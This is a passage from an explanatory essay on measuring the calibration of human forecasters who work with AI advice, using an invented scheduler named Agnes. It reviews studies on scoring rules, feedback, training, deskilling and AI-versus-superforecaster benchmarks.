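The firm could hire a random one in ten of the rejected subcontractors for small jobs and count each of their results ten times. In expectation, this gives the same score as observing everyone, and it removes the reward for hiding. But five results a year is very few, so she should also ask how the rejected firms did for other clients. The tournament had the same difficulty with its 72 conditional questions, which asked for one probability if some event occurred and another if it didn't. Only the forecast for the condition that came about could be scored.

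Decisions can also change outcomes. The earlier remedy for Agnes's calls to the permit office was to decide on the action before forecasting the result. That doesn't work for assessing her unaided judgment, because the AI's advice may prompt the action. Suppose she gives 100 permits an 80% chance of arriving on time and the AI gives them 40%. The AI is right, and only 40 would arrive on time if she did nothing. Its forecast alarms her, so she telephones about all of them, and 80 arrive on time.

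| | Brier score after her calls | Brier score if she had not called |
|---|---|---|
| Agnes, unaided | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| AI | 0.32 | 0.24 |

In the log, she looks perfectly calibrated and the AI looks useless, although the AI's warning saved the permits. The software solves this by hiding the AI's advice in a random fifth of cases, provided that it still saves the AI's probability. The advice can't affect what she does in those cases, so she and the AI can be compared fairly.

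Some warnings have no such comparison. Mandel and Barnes point out that doctors whose patients recover are unlikely to question their own forecasts, while intelligence analysts don't intervene themselves. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, judges disaster work by the harm avoided, such as 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000. But the larger number is an estimate of what would have happened without that work. When Marek closes a scaffold because he suspects a cracked joint, the repair crew can at least record whether the joint was cracked.

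### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

The easiest way to game a calibration test is to state the base rate every time, but this requires knowing the base rate. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing, but is allowed to randomise, can bring stated and observed frequencies as close together as desired in the long run. This holds whatever the events turn out to be, even if the base rate keeps changing.

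Randomising is essential because an opponent who knows a forecaster's fixed rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 points.

One later method uses only a running tally of outcomes for each probability, and no other information about the events being forecast. Suppose an ignorant forecaster has said 40% twenty times, and the event happened ten times, two more than the eight expected. The forecaster has also said 50% twenty times, and the event happened seven times, three fewer than expected. So 40% has been too low and 50% too high. The forecaster now chooses between them at random, saying 40% with probability 3/5 and 50% with probability 2/5. Whatever happens next, the errors in the two tallies tend to offset each other. A neighbouring pair like this always exists unless some tally is exactly balanced, because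 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, report that the error of methods of this kind shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes four times as many. Agnes is unlikely to use such a method at work, but the result shows that good calibration, even over a very long record, doesn't prove knowledge. Changing the formula for calibration error doesn't reveal the lack of knowledge either, because Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that forecasts with guaranteed calibration under the squared measure also have it under every bounded proper score. The Brier score does reveal it, since an ignorant forecaster has little or no discrimination.

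Foster and Hart (2022) show in *Calibeating* that the same mathematics can correct a real expert's forecasts as they arrive. Each time Agnes says 90%, the software replaces that figure with the share of her earlier 90% forecasts that came true. In the long run this removes her calibration error from her Brier score and keeps her discrimination, even if her habits change.

One person may not log enough forecasts to benefit in the long run. If the software started with no data, chance errors in the running frequencies for Agnes's nine probabilities would add nearly 0.02 to her Brier score in the first year, while the correction could lower it by at most 0.008 in Year 3. A correction based on the fitted log-odds line needs much less data.

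### Prizes and payments

A proper score rewards honesty on average, but a first-place prize goes to whoever scores best on a particular set of events. Suppose ten schedulers forecast five events that everyone rightly considers even chances. If they all say 50%, they tie with a Brier score of 0.25, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If Agnes instead picks a side at random for each event and gives it 60%, she beats the others whenever at least three of her five guesses are right, which happens half the time. Her expected Brier score worsens slightly, from 0.25 to 0.26, but her chance of winning rises from 10% to 50%.

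Her rivals can do the same, so she may have to go further. If 100 people each guess at random and claim certainty, about three will get all five questions right and score a perfect zero, so an honest forecaster would almost certainly lose to a lucky guesser.

The geopolitical tournament may show a mild version of this. Its participants were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, but leaderboards showed their rank. They claimed to be certain in 7.8% of forecasts and were right in only 84% of those. Forecasts made with 95% confidence were right 90% of the time. Moore and colleagues compare the extreme early forecasts to a batter "swinging for the fences". Ordinary overconfidence would look much the same, so this evidence is only suggestive. But Moore and colleagues did worry that ranking teammates against each other encouraged rivalry, and in the third year they ranked whole teams instead.

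Paying everyone according to their own Brier score avoids the contest but tempts them to hedge. A 50% forecast incurs a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, and cautious people like that certainty. In the experiments in *Lossed in Translation*, people paid by a quadratic score tended to report 50% for a wide range of beliefs near it. A payment table adjusted for their dislike of losses recovered their real beliefs.

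A common alternative uses the score to set the chance of winning a fixed bonus, as the blood-cell experiment did. *Replication* (2025), which registers an attempt to repeat earlier work, notes that Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found systematic distortion under this scheme too.

### Records from intelligence work and a tournament

Mandel and Barnes studied reports that 15 Canadian analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, which the finished reports left out. According to an account in Policy Options, the numbers also reminded the analysts what their words were supposed to mean. After exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained:

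| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.074 |
| Calibration error | 0.016 |
| Discrimination | 0.182, out of a possible 0.240 |
| Forecasts on the right side of 50% | 94% |

The analysts were underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who have to defend their work to sceptical managers and clients learn to be cautious. They also point out that managers reviewed each forecast and colleagues often contributed to it. The record is therefore weak evidence of how any one analyst would have judged alone.

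A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 more forecasts and again found very good calibration and discrimination, with underconfidence. This time most of the probabilities were in words, which the researchers translated into numbers. Only 2,013 forecasts were clear enough to code, so the result leaves out 44%. The analysts' skill did not seem to come mainly from easy topics, since the key judgments in the reports were as accurate as the rest.

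The tournament is better evidence of what improves calibration, because its organisers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and with or without an hour of training. The training covered how to use base rates, average several opinions and recognise overconfidence. Over three years, 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts. Overconfidence here is the average probability people gave to the outcomes they thought most likely, minus the share of those outcomes that happened.

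| Group | Confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Moore and colleagues put overconfidence at about 3% overall and 1% with training and teams, although their overall averages of 65.4% for confidence and 63.3% for accuracy imply 2.1 points. The half a million forecasts concerned only 344 questions. If everyone had given the same answers, the standard error of the share that were right would be 2.6 points, so the overall level of overconfidence is less certain than it looks. The differences between groups are more reliable, because all the groups faced the same questions.

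Both records predate chatbots. The US National Hurricane Center logs AI-assisted judgments, but not its forecasters' initial estimates. Mandel and Irwin say that most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts at all.

### Does feedback help?

Agnes's log can give her two kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback shows whether each event happened. Performance feedback compares her probabilities with the results, for example by showing that 83% of her 90% forecasts came true.

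Performance feedback has the better record in older laboratory work. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 45 minutes of training and then 22 one-hour test sessions. Moore and colleagues report that people in this study and a similar one improved somewhat, but that the improvement faded over time and carried over poorly to other tasks. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and found that calibration feedback improved their calibration. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence.

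In the largest recent test, reported in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another which of two cities was larger and how sure they were. One group learned after each answer whether it was right. Another also saw a score based on the logarithmic rule and, after each block of questions, a summary of their over- or underconfidence. Neither group became better calibrated.

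*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites this work for the general claim that outcome feedback and proper scores don't improve calibration. That claim seems too broad to rest on experiments with one kind of question and one score, and there is evidence against it. Niu and Harvey (2022) found in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* that people who learned the actual inflation rate became less overconfident and stayed that way after the feedback stopped. Giving them more feedback produced no further improvement. Their overall error didn't clearly fall, because their forecasts also became more erratic.

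Training seems to improve judgment more than scores alone do. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6–11% over four years of geopolitical tournaments. This evidence overlaps with that of Moore and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

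Such training may teach people something quite crude. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. The analysts gave 90% ranges for the populations of cities and answered true-or-false questions about which city was larger. Before the course, they were overconfident about the ranges and underconfident about the true-or-false questions. Afterwards, their ranges were much better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident about the true-or-false questions. People who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

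The combined results could easily mislead a manager. Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but the errors on the two tasks were now cancelling out. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, was still 19 points. The study had no control group, and most analysts took the second test within days, so it can't show how long the change lasts.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident. The novices who saw cautious AI probabilities in the blood-cell experiment changed in a similar way. Lower confidence would help Agnes in Year 3, when her forecasts are too extreme, but would probably harm the analysts in Mandel and Barnes's record, who were already too cautious. So the first use of a log is to find out whether a person is too extreme or too cautious, before anyone chooses the training.

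Experience with scores may not be enough to improve calibration. Everyone in the tournament saw regular Brier scores, but people with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Trained participants kept their advantage throughout the year, perhaps because the scores reinforced what they had learned. The experiment had no group without scores, so it can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the training.

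A log can also improve decisions even if its owner learns nothing from it. Mandel and Barnes corrected the Canadian forecasts by multiplying their log-odds by 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. This reduced the calibration error from 0.016 to 0.002. They chose the multiplier using the same forecasts, so the correction would probably help less with new ones. Their simplified version, which used only the analysts' original scale, turned 90% into 100%. That seems unwise, since a reader who takes 100% literally won't plan for the exceptions.

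### Measurement, training and reward

These uses of a log interfere with each other. Suppose working with the AI makes Agnes more extreme while monthly feedback makes her more cautious. Her calibration may stay the same, which is good for the firm, but the log will no longer show how the AI affects her judgment. If the firm wants to measure that effect, it should show her the results only once a year, so that she makes all the judgments in between under the same conditions.

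Automatic corrections need similar care. If Agnes knows that the software turns her 90% into 80%, she may start saying 95% to get her real opinion across. The log should keep her original number, and she should continue to state what she believes. Readers also need to know whether a forecast has already been corrected, or they may correct it again.

Rewarding her for her score does the most damage, because it gives her a reason to pad the log with easy deliveries, settle doubtful cases in her own favour and hedge. The main log should not affect her pay. If the firm wants to pay for accuracy, it can set a short, separate list of questions each quarter, have someone else settle them, and pay each person a small amount based on their average score, with no prize for coming first.

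## Is human calibration worth tracking when AI forecasts as well as the best people?

Human calibration is still worth tracking when an AI forecasts as well as the best people, but the most useful cases to score are then those where the person departs from the AI's advice, because someone can look well calibrated just by copying it. Unaided judgments are also worth recording, mainly because they show whether the person noticed a problem before seeing the AI's number. The fear that people lose their skill by relying on AI is a weaker reason, because the evidence for it is mixed.

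### How close are people and AI?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A system slightly less accurate than superforecasters could also produce these results, so they don't prove equal accuracy.

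The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters answered different questions from the AI systems, in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern data-rich subjects such as finance, and that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation now that systems from several companies have passed. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

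Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI bots answer the same questions. The bots are the ten that performed best on other questions. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome.

| Tournament | Professionals' average lead per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
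| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

A lead of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, while a lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% higher. The spring result covers 99 questions and is compatible with anything from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). The summer lead was even less distinguishable from zero (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The best individuals were still human, though, with four of the ten professionals ahead of every bot.

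AI now forecasts about as well as the best people on short-term questions about public events. Neither contest included questions like Agnes's, where she may know things that aren't in the AI's files.

### Do people improve on the AI?

People could still be useful if their forecasts improved the AI's. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested this with 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter. AI models, 346 managers and three investors with business-school training predicted which projects would raise the most. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking by money raised. The correlation was 0.45 for the best investor and 0.19 for the managers' combined ranking.

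Merging the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a score of 0.67, worse than the model alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which a person's final say makes a good forecast worse. But they merged finished rankings, so nobody worked with the AI. They also picked the best model after the results were known, and the highest score among about twenty models is probably partly luck. A firm that had to choose its model beforehand might benefit more from human help.

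Doctors have also scored lower than an AI they could consult. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A small Berkeley study suggests that the average may hide large differences between people. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) analysed 77 people who worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts. Each team answered ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

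| How they worked | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |

The four models averaged 0.055 on their own, and the best two scored 0.046. The people who reasoned with the AI did slightly better than any model. Those who used it to check a guess did worse than 0.25, the score they would have got by always saying 50%. All 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, which was hardly better than working without it.

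Ming describes the study as a pilot, and it can't show that reasoning with an AI causes better forecasts. Ming sorted people into styles afterwards, and those in the best group also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. Nine people might come from as few as three teams, with ten questions each. For the same reasons, the poor result for people who checked a guess is only weak evidence against asking Agnes for a first number.

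Her log can show whether her own forecasts are worth mixing with the AI's. By the formula for her aided score, giving hers some weight helps only if the average squared gap between her forecasts and the AI's is larger than the difference between their Brier scores. In Year 2 of her invented log, the gap was 0.05 and the difference 0.035, so a mixture could help, but only slightly: the best one would score 0.139, compared with 0.140 for the AI alone. In Year 3, the gap was 0.06 and the difference 0.07, so any fixed mixture would score worse than copying the AI. She could still improve on the AI's score if she departed from its forecasts only when hers were closer to the outcome.

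### Why not score only the AI and the final decision?

The firm acts on Agnes's final forecasts, so it could score only those and the AI's, and stop asking for her first number. She would no longer have to study every file before seeing the advice. The firm could also stop withholding the advice on a random fifth of cases. In Year 3, withholding it adds about 5 points to her total Brier penalty.

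One reason to keep measuring her unaided judgment is that the AI might become unavailable, but this reason is weak if interruptions are short. If she had to make 8 of her 400 judgments without the AI, the decline in her unaided score from 0.160 to 0.190 would worsen her total score by 0.24 points, about a twentieth of the loss from withholding the advice. If she lost the AI for a whole year, the decline would worsen her total by 12 points. A firm that expects only short interruptions could withhold the advice on one case in twenty and still collect a first number on every case.

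Knowing when to override the AI seems a better reason to track human calibration. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and even doctors with training in AI were misled. If Agnes follows a bad forecast, we can't tell from her final number alone whether she missed the problem or saw it and gave in. Her first number helps us tell which happened, and the two mistakes need different remedies.

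People may also have an advantage in unfamiliar situations. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes superforecasters who barely changed their forecasts of US interest-rate decisions when the central bank gave no new signal, and were right. That is a single example from a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters. Agnes asks a conditional question when she wants to know whether a job will finish on time if the firm hires a second crew.

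But people and AI can both be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Alexander notes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize math problems that year, and AI then solved one. Agnes shouldn't assume she has the advantage on a new kind of job, but she can check by comparing her first numbers with the AI's on those jobs separately.

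Accountability is another reason to record a first number. If Agnes signs off a schedule, a client may assume she has checked it independently, but she hasn't if she only read the AI's forecast and agreed. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which a person and an AI each decide independently, and a second person decides only if they disagree. On six sets of real decisions, this was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28–44% fewer human judgments.

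The procedure works best when people and AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the procedure is right 92.8% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the procedure is right 94.4% of the time, so the firm would make fewer mistakes by following the AI alone. The firm might still accept that small loss of accuracy to have a person approve every decision.

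### Does unaided skill fade?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. In a retrospective study summarised by Zhou (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

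The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors. If the two periods were of similar size and the examinations were independent, the fall is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But Sánchez treats the result only as a signal, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

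| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, neither group's results before and after AI differed by more than chance could explain. The Norwegian 95% intervals for the odds ratio were 0.79–1.34 for the less experienced doctors and 0.76–1.12 for the experienced ones. The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.73, so a loss that large seems unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different growths. A smaller loss is still possible. Among the less experienced doctors, the practice they were gaining throughout or the change in their mix of patients could have hidden it.

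Neither study asked doctors for probabilities, so neither tested calibration. In the school experiment described earlier, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse without it, but they were still learning, whereas Agnes already knows her trade. Her own first numbers are better evidence about her than any of these studies.

### Scoring the departures

Suppose the AI gives 90% to fifty events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to another fifty, of which 5 happen. If Agnes copies every number, her calibration error is zero and her discrimination is 0.16, out of a possible 0.25. We can use discrimination to detect someone who always states the base rate, but not someone who copies a good AI, because the copied numbers separate likely events from unlikely ones.

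The firm should therefore score what she adds on each case:

gain = (AI's probability − outcome)² − (Agnes's probability − outcome)²

Copying the AI's forecast always scores zero, and a positive gain means that she improved on it. The score is still proper as long as the software saves the AI's number first and she can't influence that number.

Suppose that in one year Agnes copies the AI on 340 cases and changes its forecast by 20 points on the other 60:

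| Her change | Cases | Happened | AI's Brier score | Agnes's Brier score | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 80% down to 60% | 40 | 26 | 0.25 | 0.23 | +0.02 |
| From 60% up to 80% | 20 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.06 |

Over all 400 cases, Agnes's Brier score is only 0.001 worse than the AI's, so a yearly summary would hide both patterns. The average gains could still be due to chance, but the counts are more informative. If the AI's 80% forecasts had been right, there would have been only about a 2% chance of 26 or fewer of the 40 events happening. If Agnes's 80% forecasts had been right, the chance of 11 or fewer of the 20 happening would have been about 1%. She seems to have been right to doubt the AI's 80% forecasts, but too optimistic in her own.

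Large departures from the AI's forecast take fewer cases to judge than small ones. If she lowers the AI's 80% to 60% and her number is right, about 36 such cases are enough to show that the AI's number was too high. If she lowers it to 70%, she needs about 140 cases, which would take more than two years at 60 departures a year.

The firm should also calculate the gain for her first number in cases where she began far from the AI and then gave in. If that gain is positive, she is giving in too easily. The firm can safely select these cases by the size of the disagreement, but not by how they turned out. Any reward should depend on the gain over all cases, because if only departures of 10 points or more counted, she could avoid the risk by never departing by more than nine.

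ForecastBench already scores some forecasts this way. On questions from forecasting websites and prediction markets, it shows forecasters the current market or crowd probability and later subtracts that source's squared error from theirs. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market and that none did reliably better after correcting for the number of tests. This standard is slightly too strict, because the benchmark uses a price ten days newer than the one forecasters saw. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries still did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

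The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to showing that they added something to the market price. On 57 settled questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market (lower is better). Advice can help even when people or machines use it badly, as ForecastBench's own models did with the market price. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored about 70.9 by copying the price.

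Agnes may also improve a forecast before the AI makes it, for example by telling it that a permit official is on leave. Her departures from the AI's forecasts won't show this, because those forecasts already reflect what she told it. The firm can measure her contribution by running the AI on the same cases with and without her notes. If the AI's Brier score is better with them, her notes are improving the forecasts, even in a year when she copies every one.
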